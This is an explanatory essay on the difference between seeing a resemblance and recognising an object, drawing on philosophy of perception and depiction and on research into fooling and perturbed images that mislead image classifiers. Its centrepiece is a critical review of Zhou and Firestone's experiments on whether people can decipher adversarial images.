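# Surface resemblance versus genuine recognition in human and machine vision

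## The distinction and the images that raised it

Seeing that a thing resembles an object is different from recognising it as that object. A person who says a cloud looks like a dog does not think there is a dog in the sky. A snakeskin shoe has the pattern of a snake, and a rubber duck has the general shape of a duck, but hardly anyone would mistake either for the animal. Programs that label ordinary photographs about as accurately as people do will also, with great confidence, attach labels such as "bagel" or "pinwheel" to abstract patterns that people would not normally call either. Zhou and Firestone (2019) used the cloud, shoe and duck examples in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* while trying to explain this behaviour. They suggested that such programs cannot report a mere resemblance because the programs must always pick one label from a list.

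English blurs the distinction that this suggestion needs. "That looks like a dog" can be a remark about the shape of a cloud, while "Looks like she's home!" states what the speaker believes. Moll and Tomasello (2011), in *Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality*, point out that German has separate words for part of this distinction. *Schein* implies that a thing differs from how it appears, and *Anschein* implies that the speaker sees no reason to doubt the appearance.

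### Looking like, looking to be and being judged to be

A thing *looks like* a dog if it shares visible features with dogs, such as outline or colour. The cloud looks like a dog only in this sense. A thing *looks to be* a dog if it appears to be an actual dog, even to a viewer who knows it isn't one. What the viewer *judges it to be* is a separate question, because a judgement can draw on touch, memory and what other people say as well as on sight.

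A good wax apple shows the difference between what something looks to be and what a viewer judges it to be. It looks like an apple and also looks to be one. Someone who has just bitten into it judges it to be wax, but it still looks to be an apple, much as two lines in a familiar illusion still look unequal to a person who knows they are the same length (the example is in Kennick's *Appearance and Reality*, 1967). Similarly, a stick insect looks to be a stick, even to a viewer who has seen it move and judges it to be an insect.

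An old version of the puzzle appears in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (Hicks's 1925 edition). In it, King Ptolemy Philopator sets wax pomegranates before the Stoic philosopher Sphaerus, who had claimed that a wise man never holds a mere opinion. Sphaerus is fooled, and the king announces that he has assented to something false. Sphaerus replies that he assented only to the claim that there were good grounds for thinking they were pomegranates. His reply depends on a difference between how a thing appears and what a person accepts about it.

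Recognition here means correctly identifying a thing by matching what one sees to stored knowledge of that kind of thing. Sphaerus mistook the wax fruit for pomegranates, so he did not recognise it in this sense.

Experiments seldom test all three relations together, and the pair they compare varies. A long line of work in child psychology compares what an object looks to be with what it is judged to be. The experimenter shows a child, for example, an eraser that looks like a chocolate bar, lets the child find out what it does, and then asks two questions. *Do children really confuse appearance and reality?* (Deák, 2006) gives the usual wording as "What does this look like?" and "What is this really?", each followed by the same two options. *Evaluating a Website to Teach Children Safety with Dogs* describes a version of the test that included a candle shaped like an apple.

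The first of those questions is ambiguous in the way described above. Moll and Tomasello dealt with this by first checking their objects on a separate group of 17 three-year-olds. Nearly all of the children took the objects for the real thing at first sight, and only one child identified one object correctly (some candy that looked like stones). So those objects appeared to be chocolate or stones, rather than just sharing a few features with them. Other researchers have used obvious toys, which resemble something without appearing to be it, and according to Deák, children do about as well with obvious toys as with good fakes. A child who answers "chocolate" may therefore be reporting either a resemblance or what the object appears to be, and the answer alone does not show which.

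Recent work on machines often compares another pair. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested CLIP, a vision-language model that learns from images and text together and can match pictures to descriptions. They asked whether a picture fitted "A photo of a real" dog better than a description of an object that looks like a dog. Their lookalikes were toys, statues, drawings and chance patterns, and most such things would not deceive a human viewer. The contrast is between things that only look like a dog and things that look to be dogs because they are dogs. Success on this test would therefore tell us little about lookalikes that can deceive people, such as wax apples. The meaning of any result in this area depends on which pair the experimenters compared.

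### How a classifier arrives at a label

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The most widely used list comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version holds about 1.3 million pictures under 1,000 labels. A neural network classifier passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic and outputs one number for each label. These raw scores, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative. Training adjusts the network until the correct label gets the highest score on most of the training pictures.

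A last step converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one. The usual formula is the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of label $i$, $K$ is the number of labels and $e$ is about 2.718. Raising $e$ to the power of each score makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares sum to one. The label with the largest share is the answer, and researchers call that share the classifier's confidence.

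Suppose the list has only three labels, "bagel", "pinwheel" and "baseball", and an image gets the raw scores 5, 0 and 0. The three exponentials are about 148.4, 1 and 1, so the share for "bagel" is 148.4 divided by 150.4, or about 98.7%. Now suppose a second image gets −95, −100 and −100. All three exponentials are tiny, but their ratios are the same, so "bagel" again gets about 98.7%. Shifting every score by the same amount never changes the shares. If we think of the raw scores as degrees of fit, the second image fits every label terribly but gets the same confidence as the first.

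So this confidence measures how far one label's score exceeds the others, not how well the label fits. With a longer list, the winner needs a bigger lead to reach the same confidence. Against 999 rivals with equal scores, a lead of about 11.5 gives a confidence of 99%, whether the scores are high or low.

This happens in real networks too. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested a network with ten labels for small pictures of animals and vehicles. Its confidence was 1.0 for a picture of a kind it had learned and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which none of the labels fit. The researchers then computed the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the same raw scores, which, unlike confidence, depends on their overall level. The result was 11.19 for the familiar picture and 7.11 for the house number. (In the invented example, it would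 be about 5.0 for the first image and −95.0 for the second.)

The raw scores therefore keep some information about fit that the softmax discards, though it is less clear how much. Liu and colleagues set a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar pictures and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar pictures, softmax confidence accepted about 51% and their alternative 33%, which is better but still a lot of errors. The best way of summarising the raw scores also varies between networks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the sum over all labels worked best for one network (MobileNetV3) and the single highest raw score for another (Swin Transformer). Part of the reason may be that ordinary training rewards only the shares and doesn't directly constrain the overall level of the scores, so we shouldn't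 expect that level to measure anything cleanly.

The softmax produces a winner whatever the raw scores track. They might track the curves and colours that lead a person to say that a blob looks like a bagel, or fine texture that no person would notice, and the final arithmetic would be the same. A confidence of 99% is not evidence that an image looks to be a bagel "to the network", but the formula alone does not show that the network compares images as people do, either.

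### Fooling images and perturbed images

In the mid-2010s, two kinds of images made the distinction between surface resemblance and genuine recognition an active question. Researchers call both kinds adversarial images because a person or program constructs them to cause a classifier to make mistakes.

A *fooling image* is a synthetic pattern that a classifier confidently labels as a familiar object but that people would not normally call one. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images through a process modelled on natural selection. They targeted AlexNet, an influential early classifier with the 1,000 ImageNet labels. For each label, their program stored the image that had received the highest confidence so far. At every step it picked a stored image, altered it at random and ran the result through AlexNet. The new image replaced the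 stored one for any label where it received higher confidence.

The images depended on how the program stored them. In one version every pixel had its own numbers, which could change independently, and the results resembled television static. In the other version a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position. A single change could affect the whole picture, which favours symmetry and repetition, and the results were regular patterns of stripes, grids and blobs. After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence in the patterns across the 1,000 labels was about 88%. For static it was about 22% even after 20,000 generations, although 45 labels had a static image with a confidence of 99% or more. Classifiers of handwritten digits were easier to fool, and both methods reached 99.99% confidence on them.

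Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the images showed only a few telling features of the labelled object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", orange on blue for "starfish" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". Images were selected for how strongly they matched one label over the others, so a starfish image needed only features that set starfish apart from 999 other things, not a whole starfish. The three researchers thought that a person would not come up with the label unaided but could often see why it fitted once told, and that a few images, such as the chain-link fence and the strawberry, did resemble their objects. These were their own impressions, and Zhou and Firestone observed five years later that hardly anyone had tested what people make of such images.

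To make the photograph classifier harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st label for fooling images, retrained the network with 9,000 examples of them and bred new patterns against it. Its median confidence in the new patterns fell to 12%, from 88% before retraining. The same remedy failed completely with handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds. The researchers also gave the retrained photograph network 70 pictures that people had bred with similar software, choosing ones that looked like recognisable things, and it put 45 of them under the new label. The network had apparently learned to detect the style of the software rather than to tell what looks like a starfish from what looks to be one.

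A *perturbed image* is an ordinary picture that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a classifier changes its label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect, and their alterations to ImageNet photographs were too small for the eye to detect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that the classifier labelled a gibbon after an invisible change.

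Their method is short enough to describe in full. For each number in the image, work out whether a small increase would make the classifier's error larger or smaller. Then move every number by the same tiny amount in whichever direction makes the error larger. As a formula, the change is

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where $J$ measures the error for image $x$ with correct label $y$, $\theta$ stands for the network's settings and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. For the panda $\epsilon$ was 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

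Such a small change can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave nearly linearly, which means that the small effects add up. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. If a label's raw score were a weighted sum of them, with weights averaging 0.01 in size, then moving each number by 0.007 in the right direction would shift the score by about 10.5. The softmax would then multiply the label's probability relative to its rivals' by more than 30,000. The weights here are invented, and a real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but the example shows how a change that nobody can see may decide the label. Newer networks still have this weakness. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) finds that adversarial perturbations raise confidence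 in the wrong label.

Some perturbed images have more visible changes than the panda. They may have a patch of noise in one corner or stray marks across a handwritten digit, and a patch can sometimes look like a small version of the object the classifier predicts. The altered panda photograph, however, looks no more like a gibbon to a human viewer than the original did.

Classifiers and people may respond differently to both kinds of image because they see in fundamentally different ways, or because they are answering different questions. The images seem at first to support the first explanation, and *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) defends a view of that sort. But a person who looks at a patch of red stitching and says "that isn't a baseball" is saying what the thing is, while the classifier had to choose the best of 1,000 labels.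 A person under the same rule might have chosen "baseball" too.

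## What recognition adds to seeing a resemblance

A person who picks "baseball" for a patch of red stitching may mean only that the patch resembles a baseball. Recognising a baseball requires something more, and philosophers disagree about what. This disagreement appears in two older debates, one about the meaning of the word "looks" and one about how people see things in pictures.

### Three uses of "looks"

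In *Perceiving*, the American philosopher Chisholm (1957) distinguished three uses of words such as "looks" and "appears". His sentence "The mountainside looks red" can illustrate all three. Suppose the rock is grey and a red sunset is lighting it.

In the *comparative* use, the sentence means that the mountainside looks the way red things look under certain conditions, which the speaker must have in mind but need not state. The sentence is true of this grey rock if the comparison is with red things at midday, but it may be false if the comparison is with red things in the same evening light, since red rock would probably look a deeper red at sunset than grey rock does.

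In the *epistemic* use, the sentence tells listeners what the speaker's evidence supports. A visitor who hasn't thought about the light could say it sincerely, but a guide who knows that the rock is grey could not. The evidence doesn't have to be visual. In *The Phenomenal Use of 'Look' and Perceptual Representation*, Brogaard (2014) gives the example of someone who hears a flood warning on the radio and says that it looks like they ought to evacuate. If a rational listener learns that the warning was a hoax, it will no longer look that way to them. Brogaard treats this change as the defining mark of the epistemic use.

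The remaining use describes an appearance directly, without making a comparison or implying a belief. In this sense the mountainside looks red to both the guide and the visitor, even after the guide has explained the light. Chisholm called this use noncomparative. Frank Jackson, in *Perception* (1977), called it *phenomenal* and limited it to words for colour, shape and distance, so it includes "looks triangular" but not "looks like a cow".

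Jackson's limit is probably too strict. Gu's *Propositional Intentionalism and the Argument from Appearance* (2022) discusses a counterexample from Michael Thau, "It looks red and very old". The sentence sounds fine with a single "looks" governing both adjectives, although age is neither a colour nor a shape. Chisholm himself thought that an animal could look "centaurian" in the noncomparative sense. The philosopher Alex Byrne suggests that this is possible because centaurs would have a distinctive overall appearance, including their body hair, torso, colouring and gait, which a speaker can pick out directly.

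According to Chisholm, a person can know that a thing looks so-and-so in this sense without knowing anything about so-and-so things. Gu objects that someone who doesn't know what Scandinavians typically look like could not tell whether a woman named Joe looks Scandinavian, even with her in plain view. The objection seems right for kinds of thing. A viewer could see every visible detail of a dog and still need stored knowledge of dogs to know that dogs look like that.

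The three uses appear to be related senses of one word, like the "foot" of a person and the "foot" of a mountain. The comparative use builds on the phenomenal one, because to say that John looks like Michael Jackson is to say that Michael Jackson looks a certain way and that John looks that way too. But a sentence can be true in one use and false in the other. Under the red lamp of a photographer's darkroom, green things look almost black, and someone who works there may learn to find the green folder by its blackness. "That one looks green" is then true as a comparison with other green things under the lamp, but false as a description of the colour the folder appears to have. The speaker could say "It looks green, but it doesn't look green" without contradiction. Yet it would be odd to combine "It looks green" and "It looks black" into "It looks green and black", which suggests that "looks"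 has a different meaning in each.

Philosophers disagree about whether "look" has several senses. G. E. Moore argued in 1953 that it does, because a boat can look immense and also look small. Martin replies in *Variation and change in appearances* that Moore's argument is unsound. Breckenridge argues that "look" has one meaning whenever it describes visual experience. On either view, the question "What does this look like?" from the child studies remains ambiguous.

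### How the uses match the distinction

"Looking like" is closest to the comparative use, but does not fit it exactly. On one comparative reading, a thing looks like a pig if it looks the way pigs may normally be expected to look. A cloud that looks like a dog does not look the way dogs normally look, because it is white, enormous and blurred. It shares an outline with dogs, and the speaker relies on the listener to see that the outline is what matters. Without some such restriction, the comparison would be almost uninformative. Charles Travis, whose work Gu defends, points out that a woman called Pia looks like her sister but also, on some understanding or other, like indefinitely many other things. The comparative use also covers things that look to be what they are not, such as a good wax apple, which looks just the way apples look.

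"Looks to be", like "looks", can describe how a thing appears. In *A puzzle about how things look*, Sainsbury points out that the equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look to be different in length even to a viewer who knows they are equal. Sainsbury therefore rejects the view that "The shirt looks orange" describes an appearance while "The shirt looks to be orange" states a conclusion drawn from it, which would make the longer phrase epistemic.

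Two things can look different in colour without looking to be different colours, as Sainsbury shows with an orange shirt. The wearer sits by a window, with the upper half of the shirt in direct sun and the lower half in shade. The halves look different in colour, but the shirt looks to be the same orange all over. Similarly, sunglasses make a room look darker without making anything in it look to have changed colour. Sainsbury's explanation is that a colour can appear as the colour of a surface or be present in some other way. If magenta light falls on a white card, the viewer sees magenta, but the card may still look to have a white surface.

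Sainsbury's argument about colour is a good model for the cloud, though only by analogy. The cloud presents the outline of a dog without looking to have a dog's body, and the viewer can see both facts without inferring anything. The analogy shows how "looking like" and "looking to be" could both belong to appearance and still differ.

"Looking to be" therefore needs a phenomenal use. This must be something like Chisholm's wider version rather than Jackson's, because "dog" is not a word for a colour, shape or distance. Grammar is of limited help here. Brogaard argues that "look" works like "seem", and "Deena seemed pleased" means the same as "Deena seemed to be pleased". If that is right, "looks orange" may just be short for "looks to be orange", and the contrast in the shirt example must come from context. Byrne (2024) considers "look" trickier than "seem". One difference is that English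 allows "It seems that Sam is running for office" but not "It looks that Sam is running for office".

"Being judged to be" fits the epistemic use of "looks" fairly well. Someone who has bitten into the wax apple can no longer say, in the epistemic sense, that it looks to be an apple. The fit is imperfect because people also use "looks" in this sense when they only lean toward a judgment, as when an amateur who is far from sure says that a painting looks like a Vermeer.

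### Seeing a horse in a picture

Resemblance and recognition compete directly in pictures. A person looking at a drawing of a horse sees a horse in it, but as Hopkins (2021) points out in *Depiction*, there is no horse there to see, and the viewer remains aware of the flat marks. Richard Wollheim named this experience *seeing-in*. It also happens without pictures, and Leonardo advised painters to look for landscapes, battles and faces in stained walls. A stained wall isn't a picture of a battle, because nobody marked it so that people would see one there, but the viewer's experience may be similar in kind.

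Hopkins explains the experience by *experienced resemblance*. On his theory, as *Depicting Depictions* formulates it, a viewer sees a scene in a set of marks if and only if the viewer visually experiences the marks as resembling that scene in some respect. For Hopkins, this respect is *outline shape*, the shape that a thing's edges make from a particular viewpoint or, more exactly, the solid angle that the thing takes up at that point. A round coin seen at a slant has an elliptical outline shape, so an ellipse on flat paper can match the round coin in this respect. Flat marks can match a solid horse in the same way.

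The best argument for Hopkins's theory is that it explains why every picture shows its subject from some viewpoint. An object has an outline shape only relative to a viewpoint, so marks that match a horse's outline shape must match the horse as seen from some position. Wollheim's account left this unexplained, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017). Hopkins can also explain what seeing a horse in a drawing has in common with seeing one in a field, and how it differs from seeing a cow in a drawing.

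Resemblance has a poor reputation as an explanation of depiction, largely because of Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968). Goodman observed that resemblance is symmetrical. A portrait resembles its sitter as much as the sitter resembles the portrait, but the sitter is not a picture of the portrait. Even close resemblance doesn't make one thing a picture of another. A painting of a horse usually resembles a copy of the painting much more closely than it resembles any horse, but it isn't a picture of the copy.

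These points refute the claim that resemblance alone makes something a picture, but they are weaker against Hopkins, who also requires an intention in the maker and an experience in the viewer. That experience has a direction, in that the viewer sees the marks and experiences them as like a horse. No horse needs to be present, and there need not even be a particular horse that the marks resemble. John Hyman notes that in "Socrates resembles a satyr" the verb works much as "is" does in "Socrates is a philosopher", and doesn't relate Socrates to any individual satyr. "The cloud looks like a dog" presumably works in the same way.

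Dominic Lopes raises a more serious objection. If people see the horse in a picture by experiencing a resemblance, they must be able to experience that resemblance before they know what the picture shows. But the marks may begin to look horse-shaped only once the viewer has seen the horse. Experienced resemblance would then be a result of seeing the horse and could not explain it.

Flint Schier and Lopes start from recognition instead. For Schier, a picture of a horse is something that can trigger a viewer's ability to recognise horses. The viewer doesn't have to notice any likeness between the paper and the animal, just as people recognise a friend's face without first noticing how it resembles the face they remember.

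The best argument for this theory concerns how people learn to understand pictures. Someone who can interpret a picture of a cat, and who knows what dogs look like, can usually understand a first picture of a dog without further instruction. But someone who knows that *chat* is French for "cat" can't work out from this what *chien* means, even if they know what dogs look like. Schier's explanation is that knowing what dogs look like is the same ability that the picture triggers. Lopes adds that people's ability to work out what pictures show varies with their ability to recognise the same things in real life. A recognition theory also more easily accounts for cubist paintings, many of which bear little obvious resemblance to their subjects.

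The main objection is that the theory doesn't explain why some marks trigger recognition and others do not. Hopkins can agree that a drawing of a horse triggers the ability to recognise horses, but an obvious answer to why it does so is that its marks share an outline shape with a horse. Lopes's version also relies on the idea that pictures carry information from their subjects, and *Explaining depiction* argues that this idea cannot properly account for pictures that misrepresent.

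The theories differ most clearly over what the viewer has to be aware of. Experiencing a resemblance requires awareness of both things being compared, so on Hopkins's theory the viewer must have some visual awareness of the marks. Lopes keeps this requirement too, since he thinks the viewer recognises the marks as features of the scene. But *Depicting Depictions* argues that only a recognition theory can drop the requirement, and so allow for a viewer who sees the horse with no awareness of the marks that resemble it.

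Hyman combines resemblance and recognition in his example of a silhouette. The shapes the artist cuts out fix the outline shapes of the things shown, and the viewer's ability to recognise a cat lets them see one there. The resemblance is geometric, and the viewer need not notice it. This combination seems more plausible than either theory alone, because even an unnoticed resemblance can explain why these marks trigger recognition.

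### A fooling image labelled "bagel"

Suppose a fooling image labelled "bagel" contains a pale brown ring on a patterned background. On Hopkins's theory, a person sees a bagel in it only if the ring strikes them as matching the outline shape of a bagel. The ring matches a tyre, a bracelet or a lifebelt seen from the right angle equally well, so its shape gives no reason to expect "bagel" in particular. If the image had the speckled brown of a crust but no ring, a viewer might notice a resemblance in colour but would not see a bagel in it in Hopkins's sense.

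On the recognition theory, a person sees a bagel in the image only if the pattern triggers their ability to recognise bagels. A few telling features might not be enough to trigger it. A viewer could list everything the pattern shares with a bagel and still not see a bagel in it, and would then be reporting only a resemblance. Another viewer might think of a bagel at once without being able to say why, which recognition explains more easily than an experience of resemblance does.

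Nguyen and colleagues thought that people could often see why a label fitted once they knew it. Both theories can explain this. The word "bagel" may draw attention to a resemblance that the viewer then experiences, or it may prime an ability to recognise bagels that the pattern alone was too weak to trigger. Agreement with a label after hearing it is therefore poor evidence for either theory.

The fooling images that resemble television static are different, because people can see no ring or crust in them, yet a classifier still responds as it would to a bagel. Schier described a comparable case, a blank canvas that gives people the illusion of seeing a portrait of Marilyn Monroe. The canvas has no marks that could account for the illusion, and presumably it is not a picture of her.

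Nobody recognises a bagel in these images, because there is no bagel. "Recognise" is a success word, meaning that it applies only when the person is right. Chisholm similarly held that a person perceives something to be a dog only if it is a dog, it appears to the person in some way, the person takes it to be a dog, and the person has adequate evidence for doing so. Taking something to be a dog requires much less. In one of Chisholm's examples, Karl sees a fox and takes it for a dog. Someone might likewise take a fooling image for a photograph of a bagel. A more careful viewer might recognise that the image resembles a bagel. This is also a success, but it requires only that the resemblance exists.

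The phrase "ability to recognise horses" in Schier's theory needs some care, because a drawing can trigger the ability even though there is no horse to recognise, much as burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm.

Recognition requires more than a match between what a viewer sees and what the viewer knows about a kind of object, even when the viewer is an expert. Briscoe (2016), in *Depiction, Pictorial Experience, and Vision Science*, notes that a person can learn to recognise ducks by looking at a well-made decoy. That person may know what ducks look like as well as any birdwatcher and may respond identically to a duck and to another decoy, but only the response to the duck is recognition. Measuring a viewer's responses can reveal at most the match, because whether a response counts as recognition also depends on what the object is.

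### Whether people see kinds or only judge them

Stored knowledge of dogs might change what a person sees, or only what the person concludes. Susanna Siegel argues that people can see what kind of thing an object is, as well as its colour and shape. Her best-known example is a person who cannot tell pine trees from other trees and takes a job cutting down all the pines in a mixed wood. After some weeks, the pines stand out at a glance. Siegel argues that the pines now look different to this person, and that the best explanation is that the person's visual experience now presents them as pines.

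Byrne disagrees. As Gu presents his view, a woman who looks Scandinavian looks to have straight blond hair, a small nose and pale skin, and her appearance may include nothing about where she is from. Byrne could similarly say that the woodcutter has learned to see a complicated pattern of shape and colour that pines share, and uses the idea of a pine only when judging what the tree is.

The woodcutter might mistake a perfect plastic pine for a real one. If Siegel is right, the visual experience is itself mistaken, because it presents the plastic tree as a pine. If Byrne is right, the experience may be entirely accurate about the shape and colour, and only the woodcutter's judgement is mistaken. The woodcutter would probably say and do the same things in both cases, so ordinary behaviour cannot show which view is right.

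Siegel and Byrne differ on what it means for a wax apple to look to be an apple. On Siegel's view, visual experience presents it as an apple. On Byrne's, it looks enough like an apple that a viewer with no other information would judge it to be one. If Byrne is right, the difference between the wax apple and a cloud that looks like a dog might be a matter of degree.

Gu doubts that appearances can play the role either view gives them, because different kinds of thing can look the same overall. Travis, whom Gu follows, goes further and denies that visual experience presents things as being one way or another. On his account, seeing brings a thing into view, and the viewer then has to judge what it is.

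People may still be able to know by sight what a thing is. According to *The scope of perceptual knowledge*, if we can know visually that something is a bottle of milk, we know it from the way it looks, and such knowledge can extend beyond facts about appearance. Byrne and Siegel could both accept this.

The woodcutter example also has a simpler explanation than Siegel's, since the weeks of practice may just have changed which parts of a tree the person attends to. A better test would keep the visible features the same while changing what the object appears to be. Images that change category when rotated come close to this.

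## The view that classifiers are forced to report a resemblance

A person can say that a golden blob looks a bit like a bagel without calling it a bagel, but AlexNet had to give the same blob one of 1,000 labels, such as "bagel" or "pretzel". Zhou and Firestone think this difference in tasks accounts for part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision.

Their paper ends on this idea. They write that the fooling images look like pinwheels and bagels, or at least more like those than like baseballs or roofs, but don't look to be pinwheels and bagels. They add, "Perhaps CNNs would agree, if they could." A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over a picture. All the classifiers in their experiments were CNNs.

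### Making the comparison fair

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the view a more general basis in the distinction linguists draw between what a speaker knows about a language (competence) and what the speaker says on a given occasion (performance). A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Psychologists apply the same distinction to infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. They may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

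Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. A classifier usually has to pick from a limited list, while people can usually answer as they like, so their answers may differ even if they see much the same thing. One way to make the test fair is to give people the same constraints as the machine. This doesn't guarantee that the test will find a similarity. Researchers once wondered whether chimpanzees fail to learn language only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees and people really do differ in their ability to learn language.

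Applied to fooling images, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A classifier must give every image a label from its list, whether or not any label fits.
2. People who must also choose from a list often choose the classifier's label.
3. They do so because the image shares visible features with things of that kind, and the classifier responds to at least some of the same features.
4. People who can answer freely reject the label because the image only looks like a bagel and does not look to be one.
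5. So part of the apparent gap between people and classifiers comes from the task, not from how they see.

The conclusion covers only part of the gap between people and classifiers, and Zhou and Firestone allow that there may be other reasons to doubt that the two are alike.

### The eight experiments

Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online, with a separate group for each experiment. They told most of the participants about a machine that can identify what is in a picture but sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. They excluded anyone who did not finish or whose typical response took less than a second, which left between 161 and 195 people in most groups and 368 in the largest.

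The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. Each image appeared with AlexNet's label and a *foil*, a wrong label offered as the alternative. The researchers drew the foil at random from the labels of the other 47 images. Participants had to pick one of the two labels and could not answer "neither", a design called a *forced choice*. They picked AlexNet's label on 74% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They chose it more often than the foil for 45 of the images and less often for the other three.

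A random foil can be easy to rule out. Someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob only because bagels are orange-yellow. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second-ranked label as the foil, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement fell to 62%, with chance again at 50%.

In the next two experiments, people saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer as before. Another group was asked "What is this?" about each image and picked a label. The second version matters more to the argument because these people were labelling the images themselves, not predicting a machine's answer. In both groups, about 10% of choices matched AlexNet's, against about 2% expected by chance. For 63% of the images, AlexNet's label was among the five labels the first group chose most often. Random choices would have put it there for about 10%.

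The television-static experiment reversed the procedure. Participants saw a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and picked the best match from eight static images. They agreed with the machine on 29% of trials, where chance was 12.5%.

The last three experiments used perturbed images. One set contained 100 handwritten digits with stray marks that had caused LeNet, a digit-reading network, to misread them. The marks changed up to 14% of the pixels. Participants chose among the nine digits other than the original. Another set contained 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, covering about 2% of the picture. One patch led the network Inception V3 to label a subway train "milk can". The final set contained 106 3D computer models of familiar objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that Inception V3 labelled "power drill" from several angles. For the patches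 and the 3D objects, participants chose between the machine's label and another label picked at random, both illustrated with photographs.

| Task | Images | Options | Average agreement (chance) | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or random foil | 48 patterns | 2 | 74% (50%) | 98% | 94% |
| Machine's first or second choice | same 48 | 2 | 62% (50%) | 91% | 71% |
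| Guess the machine's label | same 48 | 48 | 10% (2%) | 88% | 79% |
| "What is this?" | same 48 | 48 | 10% (2%) | 90% | 81% |
| Match static to a label | 8 static images | 8 | 29% (12.5%) | 81% | 100% |
| Altered digits | 100 digits | 9 | 16% (11%) | 89% | 73% |
| Corner patches | 22 photographs | 2 | 73% (50%) | 87% | 100% |
| 3D objects | 106 objects | 2 | 60% (50%) | 83% | 78% |

Zhou and Firestone reported average agreement only for their first experiment. For the others, they reported the share of people and the share of images for which agreement was above chance. The other averages come from a reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues.

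The share of participants who agree with the machine more often than chance doesn't measure how often they agree with it. A person guessing blindly among 48 labels will match the machine on about one image in 48, so matching it on two is enough to score above chance. That is why 88% of participants could score above chance even though the average participant disagreed with AlexNet about nine times in ten. The chance baseline for that 88% is below 50%. Zhou and Firestone split people who scored exactly at chance evenly between the two sides, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing.

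Firestone defended the measure when reviewing the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*. He compared it to a diet study, which can report how many people lost weight or how much they lost. If 95% of dieters lose something, the diet isn't completely useless, even if nobody loses much. Zhou and Firestone had wanted to refute a statement by Nguyen and colleagues that some fooling images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and counting the people who scored above chance is a reasonable way to do that. According to the review, Nguyen later agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Zhou and Firestone had also made stronger claims, such as "surprisingly universal agreement".

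Average agreement was above chance in all eight experiments, which clearly supports the modest claim. The argument about forced choice needs stronger evidence, because even a very slight resemblance would put most people a little above chance.

These classifiers all date from the 2010s or earlier, with LeNet designed in the 1990s, AlexNet in 2012 and Inception V3 in 2015. None of them could answer a question in words, so the phrase "if they could" described them fairly.

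### How well the steps hold up

Classifiers of this kind have to choose a label because their designers gave them no other output, but they don't have to be confident in it. AlexNet could have spread its confidence almost evenly, at about 0.1% for each of its 1,000 labels, and still have chosen "bagel" by a tiny margin. Instead, it was usually very confident about the patterned images, and the forced choice doesn't explain why.

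Zhou and Firestone have a partial reply. They suggest treating a whole group of participants as one classifier, counting each choice as a vote and applying the softmax to the totals. In the static experiment, an average of about 48 of the 167 participants chose the machine's match. If the others had divided evenly, each of the seven alternatives would have had about 17 votes. Entering those counts in the softmax formula gives the leading answer a confidence of practically 100%. Entering the same votes as proportions, 0.29 against 0.10, gives it only about 15%. High confidence can therefore reflect a fairly mild preference, depending on the scale of the scores. This also means we can't compare a classifier's confidence directly with a percentage of human choices.

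Whether people "often" choose the classifier's label depends on how many labels they see. Suppose that on each trial a participant either sees the connection between image and label or guesses blindly. Agreement of 74% with two labels would then mean that participants saw the connection about 48% of the time. Agreement of 10% with 48 labels would mean they saw it about 8% of the time, even though the images were the same. This is probably because a person with two options can choose the classifier's label by ruling out the other one. Someone who thinks a blob looks nothing like a pinwheel will choose "bagel" even if it doesn't look much like a bagel either.

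According to Firestone's review, another reason for the low figure is that participants often answered within a few seconds, too fast to have read 48 labels. Some may therefore have missed a label they would have preferred. This probably lowered agreement, but AlexNet chose from a much longer list, and the experiments closest to its task produced matches on only about one trial in ten.

The digit experiment provides the weakest support. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) reports that most participants answered "8" to nearly everything. The machine's digits came out above chance because people seldom chose any of the other digits. Perhaps stray marks make most digits look a bit more like an 8. If so, the participants were reporting a resemblance, but usually not the one that matched LeNet's answer.

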